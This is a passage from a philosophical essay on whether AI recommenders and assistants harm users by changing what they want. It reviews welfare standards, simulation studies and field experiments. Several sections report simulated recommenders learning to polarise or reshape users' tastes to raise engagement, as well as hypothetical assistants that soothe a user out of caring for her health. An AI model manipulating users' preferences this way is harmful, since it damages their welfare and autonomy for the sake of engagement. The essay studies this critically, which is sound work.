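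Sales have not changed, so someone who looks only at total demand sees a higher price and €7 spent for nothing. Total demand after the campaign shows that the first jacket sold is worth €20, but not that before the campaign it went to Gita, who values it at €10. By the later tastes, moving the jacket to Hugo creates €10 of value, more than the campaign's €7 cost. By the earlier tastes, the move destroys €5 of value, and the campaign's cost brings the loss to €12. With two buyers, the standpoints can disagree even though the price has risen.

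Shapiro's objection concerns totals across people, so it does not affect the verdict on the woman who bought the soft drink, who was worse off by both sets of her own tastes. This part of Dixit and Norman's method still works for judging whether an influence harmed a particular person.

Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, gives a case in which advertising leaves a whole group of buyers worse off by any preferences that rank more above less, whether or not the advertising changed them. Two groups trade two goods, and the sellers use up some of their own goods to make the buyers keener on what they sell. The price rises so much that the sellers end up consuming more of both goods. Since the total supply is fixed, the buyers end up with less of both. Under Steedman's simplifying assumptions, the buyers are no better off by their new preferences than if they had never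 traded, and worse off by their old ones.

Steedman does not expect the rankings to agree in general. He asks what to do if an outcome is slightly better by well-informed preferences but far worse by ill-informed ones, and leaves the question open. One could approve an influence only if every standpoint accepts it, or weigh the standpoints against each other.

### Influence that no version of the person rejects

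Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of the first kind. They do not want to forbid influence altogether, because for a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot it may be the main reason to build the system. They call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of policy $\pi$ when we rate every step by the person's preferences in cognitive state $\theta$. The policy must do at least as well as inaction by the preferences of every state in $\Theta$, the set of states that some policy could bring about. A state counts even if the policy under review would never produce it.

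Several policies may pass, so Carroll and colleagues also require Pareto efficiency. This excludes a policy if another passing policy is at least as good according to every $\theta$ and better according to at least one.

For an example of an influence that passes, suppose Alice's assistant could offer her cooking lessons instead of soothing her. Three versions of Alice are reachable: Alice as she was when she asked for help, Alice after she has learned to enjoy cooking, and Alice after the soothing. Each version rates a year under each policy, with inaction scored as zero.

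| Policy | Alice when she asked | Alice who enjoys cooking | Soothed Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soothing | −20 | −15 | +20 |
| Short cooking course | +3 | +8 | +1 |
| Full cooking course | +6 | +15 | +2 |
| Full course with a weekly takeaway | +4 | +10 | +9 |

Soothing fails because two of the three versions of Alice object to it. All the courses pass, although they would change what she wants. The Pareto condition then removes the short course, which every version of her rates below the full one. It cannot choose between the remaining two policies, because the soothed Alice prefers to keep the takeaway and the other two don't. By the definition of harm, the full course benefits Alice on any of the three sets of preferences, so nobody has to decide which set is right.

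The result is fragile, however. If the soothed Alice found chopping vegetables so tedious that she rated every course at −1, all of them would fail, even if the developers never intended to soothe her. It is enough that the assistant could. The more ways a system can change a person, the more versions of her have to accept whatever it does. A very persuasive assistant could probably produce an Alice who resents any help at all, and then no course would pass.

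### Why inaction usually wins

Inaction always passes, because every version of a person is comparing it with itself. For Bob, it is the only policy that passes. Over three steps, the natural Bob gives inaction a total of +30, and each exposure to conspiracy content lowers that total by 110, so a policy with even one exposure fails.

The influenced Bob rates inaction at −300, the worst score available, but he cannot object to it under the test. Carroll and colleagues describe their rule as guaranteeing no harm to any "self", which is true only if we measure harm relative to inaction. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system started, the system would still leave him alone under this rule and let him drift back to his natural state, against his strong wish to stay as he is. Most people would welcome this, since it avoids the lock-in that the before-standard produces. But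 the rule favours the natural Bob because inaction is the default, even though the two Bobs have not agreed on anything.

*Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule for recommending inaction so often that it gives little guidance about real systems. Carroll and colleagues concede that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that when only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That response is reasonable for a companion chatbot but harder to accept for a school, because almost any pupil could become someone who would object to almost any given lesson.

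Failing the test also does not show that an influence harmed anyone, only that some version of the person rates it below inaction. A matching test for harm would require every version to rate it below inaction. The influence on the woman who bought the soft drink meets that test if her two sets of tastes are the only reachable ones. Alice's soothing does not, because the soothed Alice approves of it. Requiring unanimity for both harm and benefit therefore leaves most of the difficult cases without a verdict.

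### Weighting past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers an alternative in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person facing a decision somewhat like a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Each self has a weight, and she should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the values her selves assign to it. No self has a veto, so the method can still select an option when they disagree. Pettigrew's subject is how a person should choose for herself, but we can use the same average as the measure $W$ in the definition of harm.

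Suppose the past Alice, before her health problems, ate whatever she liked and saw nothing wrong with it. The present Alice asks for help. The future Alice differs between the two lives, and here each version rates only her own life.

| | Life without the soothing | Life with the soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Past Alice | 0 | 20 |
| Present Alice | 10 | −20 |
| Future Alice in that life | 12 | 30 |

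If the three selves have equal weight, the life with the soothing scores 10 and the life without it about 7.3, so the assistant benefited her. If we leave out the past Alice and weight the other two equally, the scores become 5 with the soothing and 11 without it, so the assistant harmed her. For other weightings that leave out the past Alice, the assistant harmed her if the present Alice has more than 37.5% of the weight and benefited her if the present Alice has less.

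One could weight each self by how long it lasts. The soothed Alice may live for forty years and the worried one lasted a few months, so the soothed Alice's standpoint would count for nearly everything. An assistant could then secure a favourable verdict just by changing her early. One could instead give less weight to selves with little psychological connection to the present one, in the spirit of Parfit's view of identity. A thorough transformation would then earn the assistant less credit than a slight one, which seems an improvement. But the standpoint of a pupil whom a good school has transformed would also count for less when we judge the school.

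Fixing the weights does not fully protect the average from influence, because the assistant can still change the ratings. When the present and future Alice had equal weight, the soothing counted as a harm. If the assistant made her twice as enthusiastic about her new life, raising the future rating from 30 to 60, that life's score would rise from 5 to 20 and the soothing would count as a benefit. Rescaling each self's ratings to run from 0 to 1 would prevent this, but then a mild preference between two lives would count as much as a strong one.

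A weighted average can also override a verdict that both standpoints share. Suppose the earlier tastes of the woman who bought the soft drink get 40% of the weight and her later tastes get 60%. Without the campaign her tastes never change, so her score is 8. With the campaign it is $0.4\times2.5+0.6\times12.5=8.5$. The campaign now counts as a benefit, although it left her worse off by either set of tastes. This happens because each future self rates only her own life, as on the diagonal view.

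### The opinion of someone she will never be

To avoid that result, we could let every possible future self rate every life, so that the same selves rate both lives in any comparison. Bykvist objects that when we ask which of two lives is better for someone, it should not matter what she would think of them if she were leading some third life.

His example of the philosopher who can teach in Oxford or play the fiddle in Sweden shows the problem with averaging across possible selves. On the numbers used earlier, she would rate Oxford at 0 and Sweden at −2 if she taught in Oxford, and Oxford at 6 and Sweden at 8 if she played the fiddle. If we weight these two selves equally, both lives average 3. Now suppose she could also have become a nun, who would have rated Oxford at 4 and Sweden at −6. Including the nun puts Oxford ahead, at about 3.3 to 0. If the third possible self had instead been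 a sailor who rated Oxford at −6 and Sweden at 4, Sweden would be ahead by the same scores. She has no intention of becoming a nun or a sailor, and it is hard to see why the ratings she would give as either should settle whether she is better off in Oxford.

The objection is more serious when somebody else controls which lives are possible. A company could change the verdict on how its recommender treats readers by giving it the ability to turn them into lovers of gossip, even if that ability were never used, because the gossip-lovers they could have become would now count. Unambiguous desirability has this weakness in a stronger form, because a single possible self can block an option. In the choice between cooking lessons and inaction, the soothed Alice who finds chopping vegetables tedious is a third self, and she alone can block the lessons.

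One option is to consult only the selves who belong to the two lives being compared. In the case of three possible lives where each self has a different ranking, this produces the cycle in which every life is worse than another. Consulting all three selves about each pair removes the cycle but lets the third life affect the comparison. Letting each self rate only her own life avoids both problems but brings back the result about the soft drink. I don't see a way to avoid all three results, so anyone who combines standpoints has to decide which is the least bad.

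### Permission given in advance

Another way to connect the standpoints is to let the earlier self decide how the later one may come about. Alice could tell the assistant that it may change her tastes by getting her to try new dishes, but may not make her care less about her health. Unlike the before-standard, these meta-preferences do not hold her to what she wants to eat today. If she comes to love lentils after trying them, she has changed in a way she allowed, so her new taste can count.

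Advance permission can also distinguish cases with the same numbers. On a day when she has energy, Diana might tell her AI trainer that it may nudge her off the couch when she is tired. Bob never gave his recommender any such permission. A patient can even permit changes whose results he cannot foresee, by telling a therapist to question his plans and accepting that he may end up with different ones.

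Permission does not guarantee a good result. Derek could have authorised his assistant to make him a poet and still hated the life. His agreement would make it harder to say that the assistant wronged him, but it would not change his welfare. Meta-preferences are therefore a better guide to what an influencer may do than to how well someone's life turned out.

Most people have also never thought about how a feed may change them, so somebody has to supply a default. *Constructive Alignment* proposes five meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do while it tries to improve a person's well-being. Its authors chose these five and say others are possible. A system should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper values, and at the end she should still endorse what happened. It should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend, and it should keep her options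 open when it is unsure what she wants. The fifth meta-preference limits how far the system may shift her preferences.

If the conspiracy theories are false, the limit on factual errors protects Bob. Alice is less well protected if she knows the risks and no longer minds them. Her beliefs are accurate, she endorses the outcome, and the soothing has probably reduced the conflict between her cravings and her values, because she no longer holds the values that opposed those cravings. If the assistant is also confident about what she wants, only the fifth limit still protects her.

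### A limit on how far a system may shift someone

*Constructive Alignment* calls this fifth limit bounded influence. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with her expected preferences under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)=d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr).$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences. A policy is acceptable only if it stays within a total budget $B$ and a limit $\delta_{\max}$ at each step:

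$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)\le B,\qquad \Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all }t.$$

Unlike Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective, which permits no departure from the baseline, this leaves room for a good recipe.

Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures a user's taste for documentaries, that it would stay at 0.50 without the system, and that $\delta_{\max}$ is 0.10 and $B$ is 1. If the feed lowers the number by 0.01 a week, it reaches the single-step limit of 0.40 after ten weeks and must stop there. The weekly gaps from 0.50 then add up to 0.55. If her taste stays at 0.40, each further week adds 0.10, and the sum exceeds the total budget in the fifteenth week, although the feed has stopped changing her taste.

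The total therefore depends on how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. Even a lasting shift of 0.02 would use up the budget in fifty weeks. This makes sense if the shift is unwelcome, but a child who comes to love reading will also move further from her baseline total each year she keeps loving it.

The single-step limit is meant to control how fast the user's preferences change, but the formula restricts how far they are from the baseline at each moment. If the baseline stays at 0.50, a system could move her from 0.60 to 0.40 in one week, a change of 0.20, and still be within a limit of 0.10 in both weeks. A true speed limit would have to compare her preferences from one week to the next, allowing for any change that would have happened under the baseline.

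Because the formula compares expected preferences, it can also miss large changes in opposite directions. If a policy has an even chance of moving her taste to 0.20 or to 0.80, her expected taste is still 0.50 and the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this because it compares whole probability distributions. The formula could be fixed by measuring the distance between distributions instead of between averages.

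### Who chooses the baseline, and who can change the permission

The harder problem is choosing the baseline $\pi_0$. *Constructive Alignment* leaves it open, along with $d$, $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$, and suggests that it should vary with the context. It might be minimal intervention for many systems, and what a human tutor would have done for a teaching system. But with a tutor as the baseline, a chatbot that left a pupil indifferent to mathematics would count as influencing her, because a good tutor would have changed her. To stay within the limit, the chatbot would have to shift her preferences, and someone would have to decide beforehand that liking mathematics is an improvement. The paper accepts that a no-intervention baseline is also unsuitable when someone's present course involves addiction or violence.

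If the company chooses the baseline, it can pick last year's version of its own product, which may already have caused most of the change in what the user wants. If the user chooses, her choice will reflect her current preferences, including any the product has given her. A regulator would be more independent of the company, but it would need its own view of which changes are good for people, and so would rely on something like an objective list. It seems most defensible for the user to say which kinds of change she wants and which methods she accepts, and for someone without a stake in her engagement to estimate how she would have developed without the system.

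The permission can also change. Treating meta-preferences as part of $\theta$ would bring them under the same limit, but a small change in a meta-preference can allow a very large change in everything else. Alice might move from "do not make me care less about my health" to "do whatever makes me happiest". This is a single step if we count how many of her attitudes have changed, but it permits all of the soothing.

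She could guard against this by setting rules in advance for revising her instructions, such as first requiring a month away from the assistant and a conversation with her doctor. This binds her as Ulysses was bound, but with a way out. The earlier Alice controls the procedure but not the result, so a later Alice who has honestly changed her mind can still revise the instructions. The safeguard works only if a month is long enough for the assistant's influence to fade. If the soothing has changed her permanently, she will still ask for the fast food after the month away and the doctor's appointment.

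## Whether AI systems change what people want or only what they do

Alice's new desire for fast food is an assumption of the example. In real life, her assistant's developers would see only that she had started ordering it. She might want it more than before, be wrong about the risks, or be giving in to a craving against her own settled view. The before-standard and the after-standard can disagree about the assistant only in the first case, because in the other two her preferences have not changed and both standards use the same ranking.

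How often the hard case arises therefore depends on a factual dispute. On one view, AI systems mostly learn what people already like or exploit weaknesses they already have. On the other, long use changes what people want. Each view could be true of different people, and it is hard to tell which applies from the data that companies ordinarily collect.

### The recommender's feedback loop

A recommender that learns from its users predicts how likely a user is to click on each item, shows her the items with the highest predictions, and records what she does. Its developers then retrain it on that record, and the cycle repeats.

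Suppose a user likes football clips and documentaries equally, and clicks on 30% of whatever is at the top of the page and 10% of whatever is further down. Because of a few chance clicks early on, the recommender predicts that she will click on 21% of football clips and 19% of documentaries, so it puts football at the top. After a hundred visits, it has recorded 30 clicks on football and 10 on documentaries. Once retrained, it predicts that she will click on football three times as often as on documentaries, which is correct as long as football stays at the top.

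*Performative Prediction* (2023) uses the term "performativity" for the influence of a prediction on what it predicts. Recommendations can be self-fulfilling, because people are more likely to watch a video that the platform displays prominently. Traffic forecasts can be self-defeating, because drivers who hear that a road is clear may crowd onto it. The makers of a self-defeating forecast can notice its error, but a self-fulfilling one looks like a success.

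In the example so far, the user's tastes have not changed. The developers could discover this by swapping the order for a few weeks, since documentaries would then get the 30%. But a hundred visits full of football may also have changed her tastes. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe a loop in which people do what they like but also come to like what they do. If this has happened to her, football will keep some of its lead after the swap. In that case, the recommender's estimate that she preferred football was false at first and became true because the recommender acted on it.

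Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that developers and regulators have new responsibilities when predictions steer the world towards some outcomes and away from others. More accurate predictions would not be enough to meet those responsibilities when a system may change what users want, because a company could truthfully report better predictions of a user's clicks every month whether it had discovered her tastes or produced them.

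The loop also weakens the usual case for recommenders, which is that they estimate people's preferences and use them to find items that are good for those people. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, point out that this is an argument about welfare, measured by preference satisfaction. They find that recommender research has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has contradicted. Even with such an account, researchers would still need to explain what follows when the recommender has helped to produce the preference it satisfies.

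### Why clicks do not identify preferences

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) observe that a recommender predicts clicks while its designers hope to identify preferences, and that people often click mindlessly. Research that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises models a user as having an impulsive self and a more thoughtful self, who may regret what the impulsive one does. If a platform becomes better at appealing to the impulsive self, such a user could spend more time on it every month without any change in what either self wants.

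Even deliberate clicks can have different causes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe two students who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One clicked because he is interested in politics, the other because he noticed his friends in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, but only the first student is likely to want an article about national politics.

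We can state the problem more precisely with a standard model of choice, the conditional logit, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use for simulated users. With two kinds of item, the odds that a user picks football are

$$\frac{P(\text{football})}{P(\text{documentary})}=\frac{m_F}{m_D}\,e^{\beta(u_F-u_D)}.$$

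$m_F$ and $m_D$ are the shares of the menu that each kind takes up, and $u_F$ and $u_D$ are how much she values each. $\beta$ measures how consistently she acts on her preferences. When it is zero she picks at random, and when it is high she nearly always picks what she values most. Suppose football made up 73% of her choices at the start of the year and makes up 88% at the end. A change in the menu, in how much she values each kind, or in $\beta$ could produce this increase on its own.

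| | Football to documentaries on the menu | $\beta$ | $u_F-u_D$ | Football's share of her choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| She likes football more | 1 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| She acts on the same taste more consistently | 1 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| The feed contains more football | 2.7 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% |

The company knows what was on the menu, so it can check the last explanation. It can't separate the other two by collecting more clicks of this kind, because the model contains only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value. The figures also fit a woman who prefers documentaries and regularly clicks against her preference. If both $\beta$ and the difference are −1 at the start, football again gets 73%, and if $\beta$ then falls to −2, it gets 88%.

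Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can infer both how rational a person is and what she prefers from her behaviour without making normative assumptions. In the example, a developer might assume that $\beta$ is positive and constant, and the conclusion that the person's preferences shifted would then rest partly on that assumption. The assumption may be reasonable for someone choosing a film, but it is less so for someone scrolling at two in the morning.

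Asking a user what she wants would provide information independent of her behaviour, though people do not always answer honestly and the wording of a question can affect their answers. According to Franklin and colleagues, platforms have largely stopped using ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. That makes sense if the aim is to predict clicks, but a gap between what a user rates highly and what she watches is also one of the few signs that her behaviour has changed while her preferences have not.

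Part of the dispute is about what "preference" means. Franklin and colleagues define it as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking, and they include habits and emotional reactions. By this definition, a recommender that gives someone a scrolling habit has probably changed her preferences. If a preference is instead a ranking, she could have the habit and still rank an evening without her phone above one with it, as she always has.

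### Simulated users whose preferences are known

Simulations avoid the identification problem because the researchers specify the users' preferences themselves. Carroll and colleagues represented each simulated user's taste as an angle on a circle, with most users starting near 130°. They adapted an economic model in which people partly choose their own tastes. At each step, a user weighs the convenience of liking what she expects the feed to offer against her present taste. They also made users' choices less random when their tastes were near 80°, and much less random near 270°. A predictable user is easier to engage, so a recommender can gain by moving her towards one of these points.

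They trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another, by reinforcement learning, to maximise it over the long run. They compared both with a recommender that picks items at random, which stood in for having no recommender. The long-run recommender moved users' tastes far from where they had started and gathered them in one small region. The next-step recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Under the random recommender, tastes stayed more spread out but also drifted, towards the other point.

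Carroll and colleagues then rated what the users consumed in three ways. They also trained a penalised version of the long-run recommender, which had to do well by all three ratings at once. These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated histories:

| Preferences used to rate what users consumed | Next-step | Long-run | Long-run, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
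| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender was the best of the three by the preferences users had at the time. By the other two ratings it was the worst, and its value to users was slightly negative. Ordinary training thus produced the conflict between the after-standard and the before-standard that Bob's case illustrated with invented scores. Penalising the shifts reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30%, to about 8% below that of the next-step version. The penalised version did well by the second and third ratings, as expected, since they were part of its training objective.

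A real company could not look up its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also tested whether it could estimate them. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, using only what the feed had shown and what users had picked. The network predicted tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of change, even when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong model of how users choose. But when they trained an unpenalised long-run recommender on these estimated users, the network overestimated the recommender's combined score on the three ratings, putting it at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. The network still ranked the penalised version higher, so a company could have used it to choose between the two, but not to judge how bad the unpenalised one was.

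Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that offers a simulated user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side make her more partisan, which raises her chance of clicking on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender is not given this rule and learns only from clicks.

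In training, the recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It used roughly the first quarter of the articles to find out which side the user was on, the second quarter mostly to show her articles from the other side, and the second half to give her what she now wanted. This strategy gets more clicks. With 23 articles left, showing the strong left user only left-wing ones would get about 9 clicks. If eight right-wing articles are enough to push her to the limit, showing those first and then 15 left-wing ones would get about 12. The recommender did the same with right-wing users, with the sides reversed. It gave centrists what they liked, since nothing it showed them would change their clicking.

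Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. This definition doesn't require any intention to manipulate. They also tested a cruder rule that recommends at random for the first third of the run and then sticks with whichever source has done best. The rule earned similar rewards without using polarisation as a strategy, yet the trained recommender learned the polarising strategy every time they retrained it.

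Both simulations make it plausible that a system trained in the ordinary way will learn to change people if it can, but neither can show that real people change as the simulated ones do. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, drawing on research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes made people more partisan. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where a recommender optimising for the long run would act on its incentive to change preferences, and warned that real settings may differ. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

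The simulated "preferences" are also very close to behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans represent them as three click probabilities, and use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. A simulated user who clicks more because she is angry counts as having changed what she wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences they simulate stand for whatever drives behaviour in the moment and do not capture long-term preferences.

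Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, likewise define preferences as probabilities of selecting items, which change with what a user has selected before. They prove that if a user's preferences grow roughly in proportion to familiarity, and recent choices count most, a recommender can learn to earn nearly as much as it would if she chose items in almost any fixed mix it might want. That is a lot of control, but it depends on her tastes following that rule. Agarwal and Brown say it is well documented that recommendations change preferences. Yet one of the four works they cite, by Mansoury and colleagues, appears in Carroll and colleagues' list of simulations with hand-written rules for users, and citing such a simulation as evidence about people assumes that people follow those rules.

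### Experiments on people

Most of the experimental evidence on this question concerns politics, because the public worries about "filter bubbles" that show people only views like their own and "rabbit holes" that lead to increasingly extreme material. *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025) notes that studies have linked using algorithmic platforms to polarisation, but that this leaves open whether ideological filtering is the cause. Partisan people might simply use the platforms more. To rule this out, researchers have to assign feeds at random.

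*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, on whether video recommendations change people's views. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and gave some participants more slanted recommendations and others more balanced ones. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered surveys about their views. The more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes.

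This is good evidence against the most alarming possibility, that a slanted feed quickly turns an ordinary viewer into an extremist. In the model of Bob's case, one exposure is enough to convert him, but these participants were not so easily converted. Random assignment is also a strength because it provides a clear baseline, the same site with balanced recommendations.

But 23 minutes is very short compared to years of use. Suppose a session of that length moved an attitude by 0.02 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two groups, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each. If such shifts added up without fading, fifty sessions would move a user by a full standard deviation. The effect of each session might instead fade by the next morning, or videos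 might stop changing a person's attitude after the first hour. The experiment can't show whether the shifts accumulate, because it measured attitudes soon after a single short session.

The study also tested a fixed slant, whereas the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation experimented on each user and adjusted its strategy to what worked. A system that had months to learn what moves a particular person could have a larger effect than one that shows everyone on the same side more of the same. Political attitudes may also be a poor stand-in for the preferences that recommenders might change. Many adults have held their party loyalties for decades, while a taste for long documentaries may be easier to lose. An attitude to a policy is also partly a belief about what the policy would do, so even a large change in attitudes would not by itself have shown that people wanted different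 things.

A field experiment on the feed of the social media platform X during the 2024 US election had a different result. It concerned affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the other side rather than how far they disagree with it. One expert, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the experiment helps reconcile the mixed results of earlier large experiments. In this expert's reading, interventions that only adjust which political views people see often do little, but those that target hostility have a measurable effect. The expert adds that this was the most heated phase of the campaign, that the users' feeds were already full of politics, and that the researchers measured only short-term effects.

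Dislike of the other party is closer to a preference than most survey answers, because it is an evaluation and can persist when people agree on the facts. By Franklin and colleagues' definition, it counts as a preference. It might still be a mood that passes when the campaign ends. Someone who is angrier at the other party this week may rank the things she cares about, such as her children's school or time with her neighbours, exactly as she did before. To show a change in preference in the stricter sense, the researchers would have had to find that she now gives something up to avoid people from that party, and still does so after her feed has calmed down.

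Together, the two experiments make it hard to defend the claim that recommenders never affect people's evaluations or the claim that they easily change people. The result on X is evidence against the first, and the result of Liu and colleagues is evidence against the second. Neither experiment measured whether people would rather watch, buy or do different things after months with a system, which is what matters for the football fan whose feed narrowed over a year.

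### An experiment that could settle it

Franklin and colleagues call for studies in which researchers vary behaviour, ability and the choices on offer, and measure preference as the main outcome. For a recommender, this would mean assigning new users at random to one of three feeds for a year. The first feed would come from a recommender trained for long-run engagement, the second from one trained only for the next click, and the third would pick items at random from a broad, decent selection. Comparing the first two would show what long-run training adds, which is close to what Kasirzadeh and Evans mean by tampering. Comparing either with the third would show the recommender's effect relative to something like having no recommender. The random feed may also change people, as it did in the simulation, so researchers would need to measure preferences in every group at the start.

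Researchers should take the main measurement outside the app, where everybody has the same options and choosing one means giving up another. Participants might divide a free evening between activities, or choose between a month's access to documentaries and a month's access to sport. Researchers would repeat the measurement after a month without any of the feeds. They would then correct any false beliefs, let people practise skills they had lost, such as following an hour-long film, and measure a third time. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of differences from the random-feed group.

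| What the recommender changed | Clicks in the app | Choices from the common menu | After a month off | After information and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the user sees | Differ | Same | Same | Same |
| A passing urge or weak habit | Differ | Differ | Same | Same |
| Beliefs or abilities | Differ | Differ | Differ | Same |
| What the user wants | Differ | Differ | Differ | Differ |

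The pattern would not be conclusive for every individual, because a strong habit can last longer than a month and a real change in preference can fade sooner. Researchers should also ask people what they would like to want, and whether they would pay to have the app block some of their own choices. A user who keeps picking football but would pay to be stopped probably has a habit. A user who keeps picking it, would pay to keep it and does not wish to want something else is much more likely to have changed preferences.

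She might also have learned that she likes football clips, as someone might learn that she likes olives by trying them a few times. To control for this, everyone could watch a few hours of each kind of programme before the year begins. If that is enough to learn what football clips are like, learning cannot explain why people who spent the year with the recommender want more of them than people who spent it with the random feed.

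Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups takes about 1,600 people in each. If people's measured preferences at the start of the year correlate at 0.8 with those at the end, adjusting for the starting measurements reduces this to fewer than 600. Large platforms already compare versions of their feeds on far more users than that and, with the users' consent, could add these measurements to a comparison they had already planned. Independent researchers should choose the measurements and publish them before the year begins, because a company that chose its own could measure only clicks.

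The same design would work for a companion chatbot like Erin's. One group would use a version trained on users' ratings, another would use the same model without that training, and a third would join a waiting list. Researchers would need to see how people choose between an evening with friends and an evening with the chatbot, and whether they choose the same way after a month without it and some practice at talking to strangers. A survey about the chatbot at the end of a conversation would not be enough.

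Friendships between participants complicate this version of the experiment. If half of a group of friends get the chatbot and stop going out, the others have fewer people to see and may also change what they want. The chatbot would then indirectly affect people on the waiting list, and the experiment would underestimate its effect. Assigning whole friendship groups or student residences to one condition would reduce the problem but require many more participants.

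## Whether later endorsement or regret is a sign of welfare

Suppose an experiment showed that a year of using a chatbot had changed what people want, and most of them said they were glad of the change. That would not settle whether they were better off. If people who approve of a change usually also feel better and keep their friends, the after-standard, which judges a change by what people want afterward, will seldom mislead even someone who thinks welfare is something other than getting what one wants. But if approval rises while everything else stays flat or gets worse, the approval itself is the only evidence that they are better off.

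Harman's argument about foreseen gladness does not settle how reliably approval indicates welfare in practice. To test this, researchers need to measure how people are doing without asking whether they approve. So far they have mostly used questionnaires about mood, anxiety and loneliness. A preference theorist will not accept these as measures of welfare itself. But nearly everyone wants to avoid depression, both before and after an influence, so less depression counts as a gain from most standpoints.

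### Leaving a platform for a few weeks

People who keep using a product approve of it at least in the sense that they don't leave. One way to test whether it is good for them is to pay some of them to stop. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those assigned to deactivate spent less time online and more time on other things, such as watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. They also reported higher well-being, and they used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

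Economists often measure what a free product is worth to someone by the smallest payment she would accept to give it up. Deactivating Facebook lowered this payment. For example, a user might ask for $100 to stay off Facebook for a month, and after that month ask for only $80 to stay off for another. Allcott and colleagues therefore suggest that the usual measures may overstate how much Facebook benefits its users. Whether they do depends on why users asked for less.

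She may have overestimated how much she would miss Facebook. In that case her preferences never changed, the $100 was a bad prediction, and both the before-standard and the after-standard should use the lower figure. Or she may have had a habit that made each day off harder, and the month away weakened it. Both prices would then have been accurate when she gave them. Or the experiment may have shifted her preferences by leading her to care more about her evenings with her family. In that case, treating $80 as what Facebook was really worth to her means applying the after-standard, since the figure by the before-standard is still $100.

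We can't tell from the fall in price which of these explanations is right. A lower price also doesn't show that she would rather be without Facebook. If she still asks for $80 to stay off it, she still wants to use it, although she may have felt better without it. A hedonist would say that her preference is a mistake. A preference theorist could answer that people use Facebook for things that a mood questionnaire doesn't measure, such as following the news, and participants did keep up with the news less while they were off Facebook.

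Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) later tested the same question on about twenty times as many people as the earlier experiment. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. They paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate for six weeks and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so the two groups differed only in how long they stayed away and how much they earned. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

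Six weeks away from Facebook improved a combined index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. The Facebook improvement would move an average user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations from psychological interventions.

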